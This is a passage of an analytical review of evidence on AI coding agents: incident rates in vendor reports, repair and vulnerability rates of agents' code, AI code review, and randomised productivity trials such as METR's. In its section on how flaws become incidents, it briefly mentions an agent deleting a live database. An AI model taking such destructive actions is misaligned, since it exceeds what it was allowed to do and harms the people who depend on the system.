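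A change in headcount could close the gap only if the typical team had lost 60% of its developers (1.58 ÷ 3.98 = 0.40), which is hard to believe. If teams grew, the gap is wider.

Different samples are a more likely explanation. The figure for pull requests might come from nearly all the teams, while the figure for incidents per pull request might come from a handful of companies. Faros says that only about a tenth of its dataset covers deployments, but it doesn't say how much covers incidents.

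The way Faros combined its teams could also be responsible. Averaging percentage changes gives great weight to any team whose ratio jumps, as in this invented example of four teams with constant headcounts:

| | Pull requests | Incidents | Incidents per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three teams | 100 → 150 (+50%) | 10 → 15 (+50%) | No change |
| One other team | 100 → 20 (−80%) | 10 → 20 (+100%) | +900% |
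| Average of the four teams' changes | +17.5% | +62.5% | +225% |
| All four teams added together | 400 → 470 (+17.5%) | 40 → 65 (+62.5%) | +38% |

The averages are similar to Faros's figures. But incidents per pull request rose only 38% across the four teams combined, and didn't rise at all in three of them. A real team could resemble the fourth if it had mostly stopped developing a product but still had to deal with its failures. The example shows that the published numbers can be reconciled, but Faros has not said how it combined the teams' percentages, and nothing it has published settles whether this is the explanation.

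The monthly figure is safer to use because it doesn't depend on a ratio. If headcount stayed constant, it implies about 36% more incidents per pull request (1.579 ÷ 1.162 = 1.36), not 243%. The average pull request also grew by 51.3%, so incidents per line of changed code would have fallen by about 10%, and bugs per line by about 15%. These estimates are rough because the averages come from different samples, but larger pull requests might explain the whole rise in bugs per pull request. Faros intends to examine this in a future edition.

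Some of Faros's wording makes the results sound worse than they are. Faros claims in the report that incidents "have tripled", which is true only of the ratio of incidents to merged pull requests. It also claims that the probability of an incident per merged pull request has more than tripled. Faros repeats the claim about probability on its website but then explains that the figure is "a ratio, not a probability". One pull request can be linked to several incidents, and some incidents have nothing to do with the latest merge.

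### One company's figures under several names

*The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game*, a May 2026 blog post, names DORA as the source of the 242% and "nearly 60 percent" increases. If DORA had found the same increases independently, the evidence for them would be much stronger.

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), the report that the post discusses, contains neither of Faros's two incident figures and does not mention Faros. DORA retrieved most of its citations in February 2026, before Faros completed its analysis in March. The report was out by 22 April, the date on DORA's errata page. Faros is therefore the only source for both figures.

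The post also cites a rise in the change failure rate from 5% to 6% "in their model". That pair of numbers does come from DORA, but as sample inputs to a calculator that companies can use to estimate their return on AI. DORA's 2025 survey had linked AI use to less stable software, and DORA chose a one-point rise to illustrate the cost. Its imaginary company has 500 technical staff, needs four hours to recover from a failed deployment and loses $100,000 for each hour of downtime:

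- Before AI, it deploys 50 times a year and 5% of deployments fail, which costs $1 million (50 × 0.05 × 4 × $100,000).
- With AI, it deploys 56 times a year and 6% fail, which costs $1.344 million.

The extra $344,000 is small beside the $11.6 million that DORA's example company gains from AI in total. But the extra cost depends heavily on the assumed increase in failures. If failures rose 57.9%, as Faros's monthly incidents did, it would be $579,000. If they quadrupled, as Faros's other figures imply, it would be nearly $3 million. DORA asks readers to treat the whole calculation as a "high-uncertainty estimate".

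*Agentic Code Review*, another commentary, presents Faros's results as part of a body of evidence from organisations with "no shared agenda". It also mistakenly treats two of Faros's figures as defect rates, reporting that the rate per developer rose "from 9% to 54%". Faros's 2025 report found 9% more bugs per developer at high AI use than at low use, and its 2026 report found 54% more.

The two reports also do not establish a trend. Faros calls the rise in bugs an acceleration but warns that the reports cover different sets of companies. Its *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* shows how much the results can differ. The gain in merged pull requests per developer was 98% in the first report and 16.2% in the second, and the increase in pull request size was 154% and 51.3%, respectively. Faros did not measure incidents per pull request in 2025, so the 242.7% figure cannot be compared with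 an earlier one.

### Cortex's smaller increase

Figures from Cortex's *Engineering in the Age of AI* (2026) have sometimes been misattributed to Faros. Cortex sells an internal developer portal, a website where a company's engineers can look up who is responsible for each service and whether it meets the company's standards. It surveyed 50 engineering leaders and analysed development data from "multiple organizations", but did not say how many.

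Cortex found 20% more merged pull requests per developer and 23.5% more incidents per pull request. Together these imply about 48% more incidents per developer (1.20 × 1.235 = 1.48). Cortex defines an incident broadly, as any problem with a service that requires intervention.

In Cortex's data, the change failure rate rose 30%. This is a relative increase, so a company that started at 4% would have reached 5.2%. Cortex counts a deployment as failed only if engineers rolled it back. If they repaired a fault with a quick fix, the deployment counts as a success, so Cortex's rate is lower than one based on DORA's definition.

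These figures compare the third quarter of 2024 with the fourth quarter of 2025, which Cortex calls "year-over-year" though the quarters are 15 months apart. Cortex did not compare heavy users of AI with light users, so the figures don't show whether AI caused the changes that occurred as its use spread. The report also gives two figures for the share of organisations with a formal AI policy, 45% in the summary and 32% in the body, which suggests carelessness.

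Even so, Cortex's implied 48% increase is close to Faros's 57.9% and the 40% in Meta's internal posts. The three figures cover different periods and kinds of incident, and none has a comparison group, so their similarity may be partly chance. They are still more credible than a fourfold rise. Companies where AI use has spread seem to have had roughly 50% more incidents than before, with AI accounting for an unknown share of the increase.

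The evidence on incidents per code change is less consistent. Cortex found a rise of 23.5%, and Faros's monthly figure implies a rise of about 36%. Meta's figures imply a fall of 56%, if they all describe the same systems. All three could be right, because the rate depends on the number of changes, which grew by 220% at Meta but by 16–20% per developer among the vendors' customers.

### Failed deployments and broken builds during 2026

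Cortex's data end in December 2025 and Faros's analysis dates from March 2026, so neither covers the months when many companies moved from assistants to agents. Two other vendors have more recent data, but those data cover failed deployments and failed tests rather than incidents.

DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026) covers more than 500 organisations from April to June, all customers of DX, which sells a platform for measuring developers' work and surveying their opinions. Earlier editions compared organisations before and after they adopted AI. DX now compares quarters, industries and company sizes instead, because more than 90% of developers use AI and there is no control group left.

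Justin Reock, DX's deputy chief technology officer, reports that change failure rates moved by as much as 3 percentage points in either direction. The industry benchmark is 4%, so a company that started there could have risen to 7% or fallen to 1%. In the previous quarter's report, the largest increases were nearly 2 points. DX's summary reports the wider swings at "many organizations", but the body of the report describes them as new outliers.

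Reock writes that failure rates were volatile before AI and that AI has amplified the volatility. DX can't show that AI had this effect without a control group. Chance alone produces large swings at companies that deploy rarely. If a company deploys 100 times a quarter and each deployment has a constant 4% risk of failure, its failure rate will change by at least 3 percentage points between consecutive quarters about one time in three. At 1,000 deployments a quarter, that would happen less than one time in a thousand. DX does not break down the swings by number of deployments.

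A 3-point rise is also less dramatic by the benchmarks of LinearB, another vendor of measurement tools. Its *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) puts every failure rate from 4% to 13% in the same band for companies with 200 to 1,000 employees.

The swings go both ways, so they don't show that the average deployment became riskier. But among DX's customers with 100 to 749 engineers, deployment frequency rose by 26%, 68% and 61% in three successive quarters. If those increases compound, these companies were deploying about 3.4 times as often at the end, and they would have had about 3.4 times as many failed deployments even if their failure rate had stayed at 4%. Reock also reports that recovery times have tended to get longer, so the total time spent fixing failures could have grown even more. Meanwhile, median output per engineer, in pull requests weighted by complexity, rose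 37% in a year, from 1.42 to 1.94 a week.

CircleCI's data extend later, to August 2026, and are more encouraging. The company sells a service that automatically builds and tests its customers' code, and it analysed more than 22 million runs of that service, called workflows. A workflow can run on a feature branch, a developer's separate copy of the code, or on the main branch, the shared version from which teams usually release.

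CircleCI's newsletter Confident Commit (2026) reports in *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* that the share of successful workflows on main branches had recovered by August from a five-year low early in the year, when developers were struggling with oversized changes and broken builds. Developers were also repairing broken main branches sooner, although their workflows included more checks than before.

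A failed workflow differs from an incident because it usually means that tests caught a fault before it reached users. A higher success rate therefore suggests that developers are submitting better code, or testing it better before they merge it. It is weak evidence about faults that no test covers, as with the unrealistic stand-in for the bank in the earlier online shop example.

Delivery barely sped up, even though activity on feature branches rose 40% between the first quarter and August. Activity on main branches rose only 17%, and the median main-branch workflow still ran about 1.7 times a day, the same as in the second quarter. The busiest 5% ran 10.4 times as often as the median, up from 9.1 times a quarter earlier, so the gains went mainly to teams that were already fast.

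Confident Commit suggests that teams are using AI to start more work rather than to finish more. It illustrates the resulting delay with Little's law, which states that the average time a task takes equals the number of tasks in progress divided by the number finished per week. If a team has 20 changes in progress and finishes 10 a week, each change takes two weeks on average. If agents let the team work on 40 at once and it still finishes 10 a week, the average rises to four weeks. CircleCI sells automated checks as part of the remedy, but the pattern matches the review bottleneck that Chen and Stratton found with independent methods.

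CircleCI's recovery and DX's wider swings are compatible because CircleCI measures tests before release and DX measures failures after it. The improvement on main branches is the best evidence so far that teams adapted during 2026, since it came while the volume of work was still growing, but it does not show that incidents fell. Faros has since reported a 66.7% rise in restarted tasks, compared with 13.8% in its March analysis, which suggests more rework, though the two samples may differ. Researchers would need monthly incident counts from the same companies throughout 2026, with a constant definition, to know whether incidents peaked that year, and none of these vendors has published them.

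## Defects and vulnerabilities in the code that agents write

Few companies publish their incident counts, but anyone can read open-source code. Researchers have used it to look for faults that have not yet caused an incident and to count how often developers later fix code that an agent wrote.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 GitHub projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. Most of the adopters began between August 2024 and March 2025. The Carnegie Mellon University researchers dated each adoption from the first Cursor settings file in the project's history. They matched adopters with projects in the same programming language that had been similarly active over the previous six months, then used difference-in-differences, as Chen and Stratton did for firms.

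In the first month, adopters added three to five times as much code as they otherwise would have. That increase was gone after two months, but two others lasted. SonarQube, a program that scans code for likely faults, gave 30% more warnings on average after adoption, and a score for code complexity was 42% higher. That score rises when conditions and loops are nested inside one another, which makes code harder to follow.

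Much of the rise in warnings came from having more code. He, Miller and colleagues ran a second model that accounted for the growth of each codebase, and found that Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, though complexity was still 9% higher.

Complex code slows later work, but the researchers estimate that complexity would have had to roughly triple to cancel the whole gain in speed. They suspect that the gain also faded because many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and gave up. The gain persisted in months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings, although those may just have been busy months.

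The median project had only three contributors, so few people could object to a convoluted solution. The data end in August 2025, three months before the model release that Demirer and colleagues linked to a jump in output. The study is therefore better evidence about small projects using the agents of early 2025 than about what a company can expect now.

### How researchers identify agents' code

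Studies of agents' pull requests depend on the traces agents leave. Devin, an agent designed to work with little supervision, submits code from its own account. Claude Code adds a line naming Claude as co-author to the commit message. Replit's agent leaves a similar line, which *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found in 385,668 commits.

Developers can remove many of these traces. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that Claude Code users can replace the co-author line with any text, and Cursor users can turn theirs off. In AIDev, the dataset behind much of this research, 5.0% of the pull requests labelled as human contained explicit signs of an agent. Others presumably contain agents' code without any sign of it. One change that a dataset would label as human would have added 8,770 lines to a media player. The maintainer rejected it as probably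 AI-generated, while the contributor insisted that AI had only completed lines.

Software can't reliably identify agents' commits when they carry no explicit trace of the agent. Horikawa and colleagues trained detectors on commits with the traces removed, and at best a third of the commits flagged as agents' work had originally carried an agent's signature. Some of the others may also have been agents' work, since commits were labeled "human" if no trace was found. The detectors relied mostly on the length of the commit message (typically 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for people) and the size of the change.

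The "human" group in these studies therefore contains some AI-written code, which probably makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

### What happens to agents' pull requests

Maintainers merged 76.8% of agents' pull requests and 82.8% of people's, according to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), even though the agents' changes were smaller. A rejection doesn't always mean the code was bad. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites research in which the main reasons for rejection were reviewers abandoning the pull request, duplicated work, and failing builds or tests.

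Some reviewers may also be responding to who submitted the change. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looks at fixes for slow code and finds that people other than the submitter approved 35% of agents' pull requests and 53% of human ones. About 95% of the approved pull requests in each group were merged. In one project, maintainers accepted a deletion from a person, but the same deletion stalled when a bot account submitted it.

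Three studies followed the code after it was merged:

- Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, looked for commits labelled as reversals in the 90 days after 26,283 merges.
- Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, searched the next 30 days for pull requests that repaired a fault in the original one. Human annotators checked a sample, and a language model judged the rest.
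- Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked every line that developers and agents added to 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026.

| Outcome | Agents | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests reversed within 90 days | 6.1% (Codex) to 14.5% (Devin) | 11.5% | Kraishan |
| Pull requests repaired within 30 days | 3.7% | 2.3% | Takerngsaksiri and colleagues |
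| Lines changed by a bug fix within 180 days | 4.0% | 2.7% | Xia and Miller |

The reversal figures are the weakest of the three. Kraishan counted reversals that touched the file a pull request had changed most, so some may have undone a different change to the same file. In addition, most of the agents' pull requests came from projects outside the human sample. Codex's low rate could reflect easier tasks or more tolerant maintainers.

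The figures for repairs are more reliable because Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also compared changes within the same projects. In that comparison, the odds that a merged change needed a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people, with a plausible range from 1.10 to 2.39. The agent that wrote the change also submitted about 70% of the repairs, so people did not have to make all the extra repairs themselves. These data end in mid-2025 and include very few changes by Claude Code.

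People who use agents may fix more bugs because they do more work overall. At the customer-support company described earlier, He and colleagues found that bug fixes and new features rose by similar amounts after AI-labelled pull requests. Doing more work explains less of the result in *Who Finishes the Job?*, which counts only repairs to the specific change.

Xia and Miller found that lines of code written by agents survived about as long overall as lines written by people, but that bug fixes replaced agents' lines at a 51% higher rate. Agents' code needed more maintenance relative to people's in projects that merged more pull requests without review, about 6% more for each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed pull requests.

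*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) analysed the same 854,139 lines in 88 ways and shows how much findings about how long agents' code lasts depend on method. Code from supervised agents, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. Devin's code appeared to need changing sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses that treated every line as independent. But a single commit can rewrite thousands of lines, and when the researchers accounted for such dependence within projects, only 3 of the 22 still showed a difference.

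They also repeated Xia and Miller's design on their own data and found that the excess of bug fixes depended on how they decided which commits were fixes. Simple keyword rules agreed poorly with human judges, while language models agreed with them about as well as another person would. Xia and Miller's result may still be right, because they combined rules with a language model and found close agreement with a human in a check of 100 commits.

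Agents' changes thus seem to have needed repairs about one and a half times as often as people's, though both rates were low. Merging more changes also increases the number of repairs. If agents wrote all of a firm's pull requests and it merged 23% more of them, as in Chen and Stratton's study, the number needing repair within a month would nearly double (1.23 × 3.68 ÷ 2.34 = 1.93). This is a rough upper estimate, since people still write some of the code at such firms.

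### How often agents write vulnerable code

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, for example to read other people's data. In 2021, researchers found that about 40% of the code GitHub Copilot suggested in security-sensitive situations was vulnerable. At the time, Copilot completed short passages of code, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents.

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested six much newer models in October 2026. They took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the code around each, and asked agents to write it again from a description that did not mention security. They made three tasks from each vulnerability, ranging from filling in a function to rebuilding a large part of the program. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether a known attack succeeded.

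The agents' code worked in 74–91% of the 450 tasks. Code from the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, both worked and resisted the attack in 25.1% of tasks, compared with 24.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents did best at memory safety, where the defence is often a local check, such as whether data fit in the space reserved for them. If the description did not tell them to withhold private information, they almost never did.

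Wu and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases where earlier developers had already made a mistake, so these results don't mean that three-quarters of agents' ordinary code is vulnerable. Those developers' original code would have scored zero, so the benchmark can't show whether agents are worse than people.

Adding one sentence asking for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 24.7% to 46.2%, and two of the other three retested models gained 16–17 points. The share of working code barely changed.

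Agents are also more likely to introduce a vulnerability when similar code in the project is already insecure. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same 20 tasks in two versions of real C and C++ projects, one where similar code elsewhere in the project was secure and one where it was not. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the vulnerability 91% of the time in the secure version and 42% in the insecure one. The average gap across five models, including the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, was 35 percentage points.

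The effect was much smaller when the neighbouring programs were unrelated to the task. In those tests, insecure neighbours lowered the share of correct and secure programs by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with having no neighbours. A company with old, insecure code may therefore get worse results from the same agent than one that has cleaned up its code, especially when new work builds on the old code.

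Scans of merged code give mixed results. In data from late 2024 to mid-2025, Kraishan found patterns that suggest a security problem in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Xia and Miller found 1.51 times as many severe warnings per line in agents' code as in people's over the following year. The two studies used different scanners, projects and units, and neither confirmed that an attacker could exploit what the scanners flagged.

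### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* tracks publicly reported vulnerabilities that began in AI-generated code. Between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, it found 78 among 46,831 security advisories, and 43 of the 78 were critical or high in severity. The monthly count rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to InfoSecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*.

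Hanqing Zhao, one of the Georgia Tech researchers, told The Register (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*) that the count is a lower bound, not a ratio. AI's share of vulnerabilities may therefore be higher than 0.2%. In the other cases, the team could not detect AI involvement. One project, OpenClaw, had more than 300 advisories and appeared to be largely AI-written, but its developers had left so few traces of AI use that the team could confirm AI involvement in only about 20.

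The monthly rise is equally hard to interpret, because it could have happened even if the number of vulnerabilities per line stayed the same. Agents may be writing more code, more developers may be leaving the signatures in place, or more people may be searching for flaws, often with AI.

### From a flaw to an incident

Suppose an agent adds a page to the online shop where customers can download their invoices, and the page doesn't check who is asking. Four things must happen before this flaw becomes a recorded incident:

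1. The flaw must be reachable, meaning that a request from outside can get to the faulty code. If only the shop's accountants can open the page, most attackers can't use it.
2. The shop must deploy the code. A reviewer may spot the missing check, or the shop may drop the page before launch.
3. Someone or something must set the flaw off. Here, a person has to try another customer's invoice number. An ordinary bug may need only an unusual input or a busy evening.
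4. Somebody must notice and record it. An outage is hard to miss, but a thief who copies a few invoices a day might never appear in the shop's incident count.

Only a few flaws pass every step from warning to incident, so a change at one step can outweigh a rise in warnings. For example, a hypothetical company might have 10,000 warnings, of which 1,000 point to reachable flaws. If it deploys half of these flaws and 4% of the deployed ones cause an incident within a year, it has 20 incidents. If agents raise both warnings and reachable flaws by 30%, but better testing cuts the share deployed from a half to a third, it has about 17 incidents (1,300 ÷ 3 × 0.04).

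Many warnings could never cause an incident. SonarQube's total in the Cursor study includes maintainability problems, such as code that is awkward to change. Incidents can also rise without new warnings. For example, a scanner probably would not have flagged the shop's thirty-second payment limit, and it would not detect an agent deleting a live database.

### Whether AI review catches the flaws

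AI can also remove flaws at the second step. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 265 real changes that developers had merged and that had introduced vulnerabilities into widely used programs such as Firefox and OpenSSL. For most of these changes, the researchers ran an attack that confirmed the flaw was reachable.

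Each model found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws, with xAI's Grok 4.6 finding the most. Together, the models found 91.3%. Newer models did much better than older ones. GPT-5.6 Sol found 56%, and its successor, GPT-6 Sol, found 76%. Claude Opus 5.5 found 74% at an estimated cost of 44 cents per change.

If a company added AI review to its existing checks and fixed everything the review found, it could end up with fewer vulnerabilities than before it used agents. Suppose agents raise the amount of code by 30% and the number of vulnerabilities per line by 50%, and AI review catches three-quarters of the vulnerabilities that the existing checks miss. The company would deploy about half as many vulnerabilities as before (1.3 × 1.5 × 0.25 ≈ 0.49).

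That estimate is optimistic. Yang and colleagues did not measure false alarms, and developers who receive many of them may stop reading the reports. In 68% of the misses, the model flagged a file that contained the flaw but described the wrong problem, so a developer might have fixed something else. The test also covered only C, C++ and Rust, and only flaws that somebody later discovered.

While writing code, agents do not reliably avoid flaws that they can identify in a review, so the review has to be a separate step. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to check their own vulnerable code for bugs, the agents identified the flaw in 70% of cases.

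The estimate also assumes that people keep reviewing the code. Among agents' pull requests with a recorded review, 58% had been reviewed only by other agents, according to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026). If a company replaces its human reviewers with AI, the defects the AI catches have to be weighed against those the human reviewers would have caught.

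## Randomised trials of AI coding tools

The developers in these open-source studies chose when to use an agent. If they mostly gave agents hasty or experimental work, that code would have needed more repairs whoever wrote it. Chen and Stratton's comparison of firms has a similar weakness, since firms chose when to buy the tools.

In a randomised trial, researchers allow or forbid AI at random for each person, team or task. The two groups therefore tend to have a similar mix of developer skill and task difficulty, and to be similar in ways that nobody measured. Chance can still make the groups uneven, so researchers report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true effect in 95% of trials. If the interval includes zero, they can't rule out that AI made no difference.

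### Company trials of coding assistants

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked freelance programmers to build a simple web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot took 55.8% less time than those without it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, calls this the most repeated productivity figure in the literature it covers, although it comes from 95 people doing one short exercise.

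Employers then tested assistants on their own staff. Cui and colleagues ran the largest experiments, with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a large manufacturer. According to *AI and jobs* (2025), developers with Copilot completed 26% more tasks a week across the three companies. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives lower figures for Microsoft and Accenture separately. It also reports that Cui and colleagues called their estimates imprecise, partly because many developers did not follow their group assignment.

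Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task and estimated that AI cut the time by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval (*How much does AI impact development speed?*). *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) notes that this effect was not statistically significant after adjusting for the engineers' proficiency and familiarity with the task. It also describes a six-week trial of Copilot at ANZ Bank.

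| Trial | Design | Outcome | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelancers, one small task | Time | 55.8% less |
| Microsoft | Ordinary work | Pull requests per week | +12.9% to +21.8% |
| Accenture | Ordinary work | Pull requests per week | +7.5% to +8.7% |
| Three companies combined | 4,867 developers, ordinary work | Tasks completed per week | +26% |
| Google | 96 engineers, one complex task | Time | About 21% less |
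| ANZ Bank | About 100 staff, Python exercises | Time | 42.3% faster |

The combined figure is higher than either company's own range, so the third company or a different method of calculation must have raised it.

The gap between the early Copilot result and the field experiments is larger than the rough halving described in *Vibe Coding*, because someone who needs 55.8% less time per task can do 126% more tasks (1 ÷ 0.442 = 2.26). The two results are still compatible. If writing code takes 30% of a developer's time, as in the earlier example of a 100-hour feature, saving 55.8% of that time raises total output by only 20%.

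### METR's trial of early 2025

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, wanted to measure experienced developers on real work in codebases they knew well. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers from large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average the developers had contributed to their project for five years, and its code ran to 1.1 million lines. The trial worked like this:

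1. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and split up any that would take more than two hours.
2. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on that task.
4. The developer did the work, submitted it for the project's usual review and reported the time spent, including corrections after the review.

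When the coin allowed AI, developers could use any tool, or none. Most worked in Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers completed 246 tasks, and those with AI allowed took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, the developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts predicted larger savings, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

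The 19% figure is adjusted for a chance imbalance in task difficulty. The raw difference in time was 34%, but the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts.

Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

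Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their code very well, the codebases were large and complex, the AI's output was unreliable, and the AI lacked undocumented knowledge about the projects. They caution that the trial was too small to test any one of these properly. Inexperience with Cursor doesn't seem to explain the result, because developers who had used it before slowed down by a similar amount.

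### Why developers misjudged their speed

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest (the correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). But they misjudged how much difference AI made, which is harder to estimate because nobody does the same task both with and without it.

Some of the developers also said that working with AI took less effort, and people can easily mistake easier work for faster work. Another randomised trial, *Dear Diary* (Butler and Haniyur, 2024), found that regular use led developers at a large software company to see AI tools as more useful and enjoyable, but did not increase their trust in the tools' code.

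People sometimes underestimate the benefit. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* reports that freelancers in the Copilot exercise guessed the tool had made them about 35% more productive. The measured figure was 55.8%. The size and direction of the error vary with the setting, so it would be wrong to reduce every self-reported time saving by METR's 39 points.

### The follow-up, and developers who won't work without AI

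METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then many open-source developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, published results from more than 800 tasks:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
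| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later estimates suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. METR (2026) considers the estimates unreliable and probably too low, because the developers and tasks that would have gained most from AI were missing from the study.

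A growing share of developers refused to take part because they would have had to do about half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, and another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

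For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to two hours each and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 40 hours out of 100. If she keeps the five that AI speeds up out of the trial because she doesn't want to do them by hand, the researchers will find that AI saves no time. Correct randomisation doesn't prevent this, because it only balances the tasks that people submit.

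Agents also made time harder to measure, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and weren't sure how many minutes to count for each task.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, tries to account for the missing tasks and developers. It estimates a speed-up of about 20%, using assumptions that the analyst deliberately chose to favour high values. The estimate depends heavily on those assumptions because nobody timed the missing work, and METR thinks the true speed-up among the missing developers and tasks could be much higher.

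A METR researcher has since studied 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by METR's technical staff as a possible substitute for a trial. Transcripts avoid the problem of refusals, but they include no comparable work done without AI.

### Newer trials

At the end of November 2026, METR published *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot in which every participant had AI. METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make the same script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

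This design avoids both problems of the follow-up, because nobody has to give up AI or choose the tasks, but it can't show how either model compares with working by hand. It also covers only one task, which had a clear numerical goal and no review by colleagues, so 1.8 is probably not a good guide to how much faster a product team would deliver features.

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a larger trial of an agent, conducted outside software companies. Researchers gave 400 randomly chosen social scientists two months of free access to Claude Code, which Anthropic sells. After six months, those scientists had started 14% more empirical projects than a control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

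Some of the extra projects may still produce results, since six months is a short time to finish a paper. The free access also changed habits only moderately. For example, 42% of the scientists who received it used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering people an agent, which is smaller than the effect of using one if many people ignore the offer. Even so, it is randomised evidence that an agent can increase how much work people start before it increases how much they finish, much as CircleCI's data suggested for software teams.

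### Why the trials disagree

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) reviewed the research on coding assistants and counted 187 different measures related to productivity. A typical study used only five. Some of the disagreement between trials comes solely from their use of different measures.

In METR's first trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour of work when they could use AI, but took 19% longer. If Becker and colleagues had measured output in lines per hour, they would have reported a gain of about 24% (1.47 ÷ 1.19 = 1.24) from the same work. The company trials counted pull requests, which developers can increase by splitting their work into smaller pieces. METR avoided this by having developers define each task before randomisation determined whether they could use AI on it.

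Measuring time has its own drawback, since a task done faster may also be done worse. In METR's follow-up, some developers said the quality of their code, or how much they tested and documented it, depended on whether they had used AI. In a later survey, METR (2026) asked separately about gains in speed and in value.

Familiarity with the codebase probably explains much of the contrast between METR's first trial and the early Copilot exercise. The freelancers in the Copilot exercise started from scratch, so they had no knowledge of an existing project that the AI lacked. METR's developers had built up such knowledge over years, and they slowed down more on the tasks they knew best. The effect of general experience seems less consistent. Less experienced developers gained more in the three-company experiments and at ANZ Bank, but at Google senior engineers gained more than junior ones.

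The choice of task also mattered, because a simple web server is a common exercise and the model behind Copilot had probably seen many similar programs in training. Fixing a bug in a mature project with strict standards is a harder test.

Better tools can't explain why the early trials disagree, because the oldest tool produced the largest time saving. They may explain why METR's returning developers went from 19% slower with AI to an estimated 18% faster on projects they still knew well, but the missing tasks and lower pay make that comparison unreliable.

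*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) describes all earlier research as being about tools that complete code or answer questions. That is nearly right, although developers in METR's first study could use Cursor's agent. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that this agent had limited abilities and that the developers used it interactively rather than leaving it to work alone.

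Models have changed a great deal since. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that public models were quickly getting better at the kinds of work that go into AI research, and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure. One of METR's measures is a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

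The early slowdown is therefore a poor guide to what an agent does for a developer now. But a two-hour time horizon doesn't mean that an agent saves an experienced engineer two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and that the people who set the times had little or no prior context, like a freelancer or a new employee. Someone who has maintained a codebase for five years might need far less time for similar work in it, and would still have to check what the agent did.

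### Defects and maintainability

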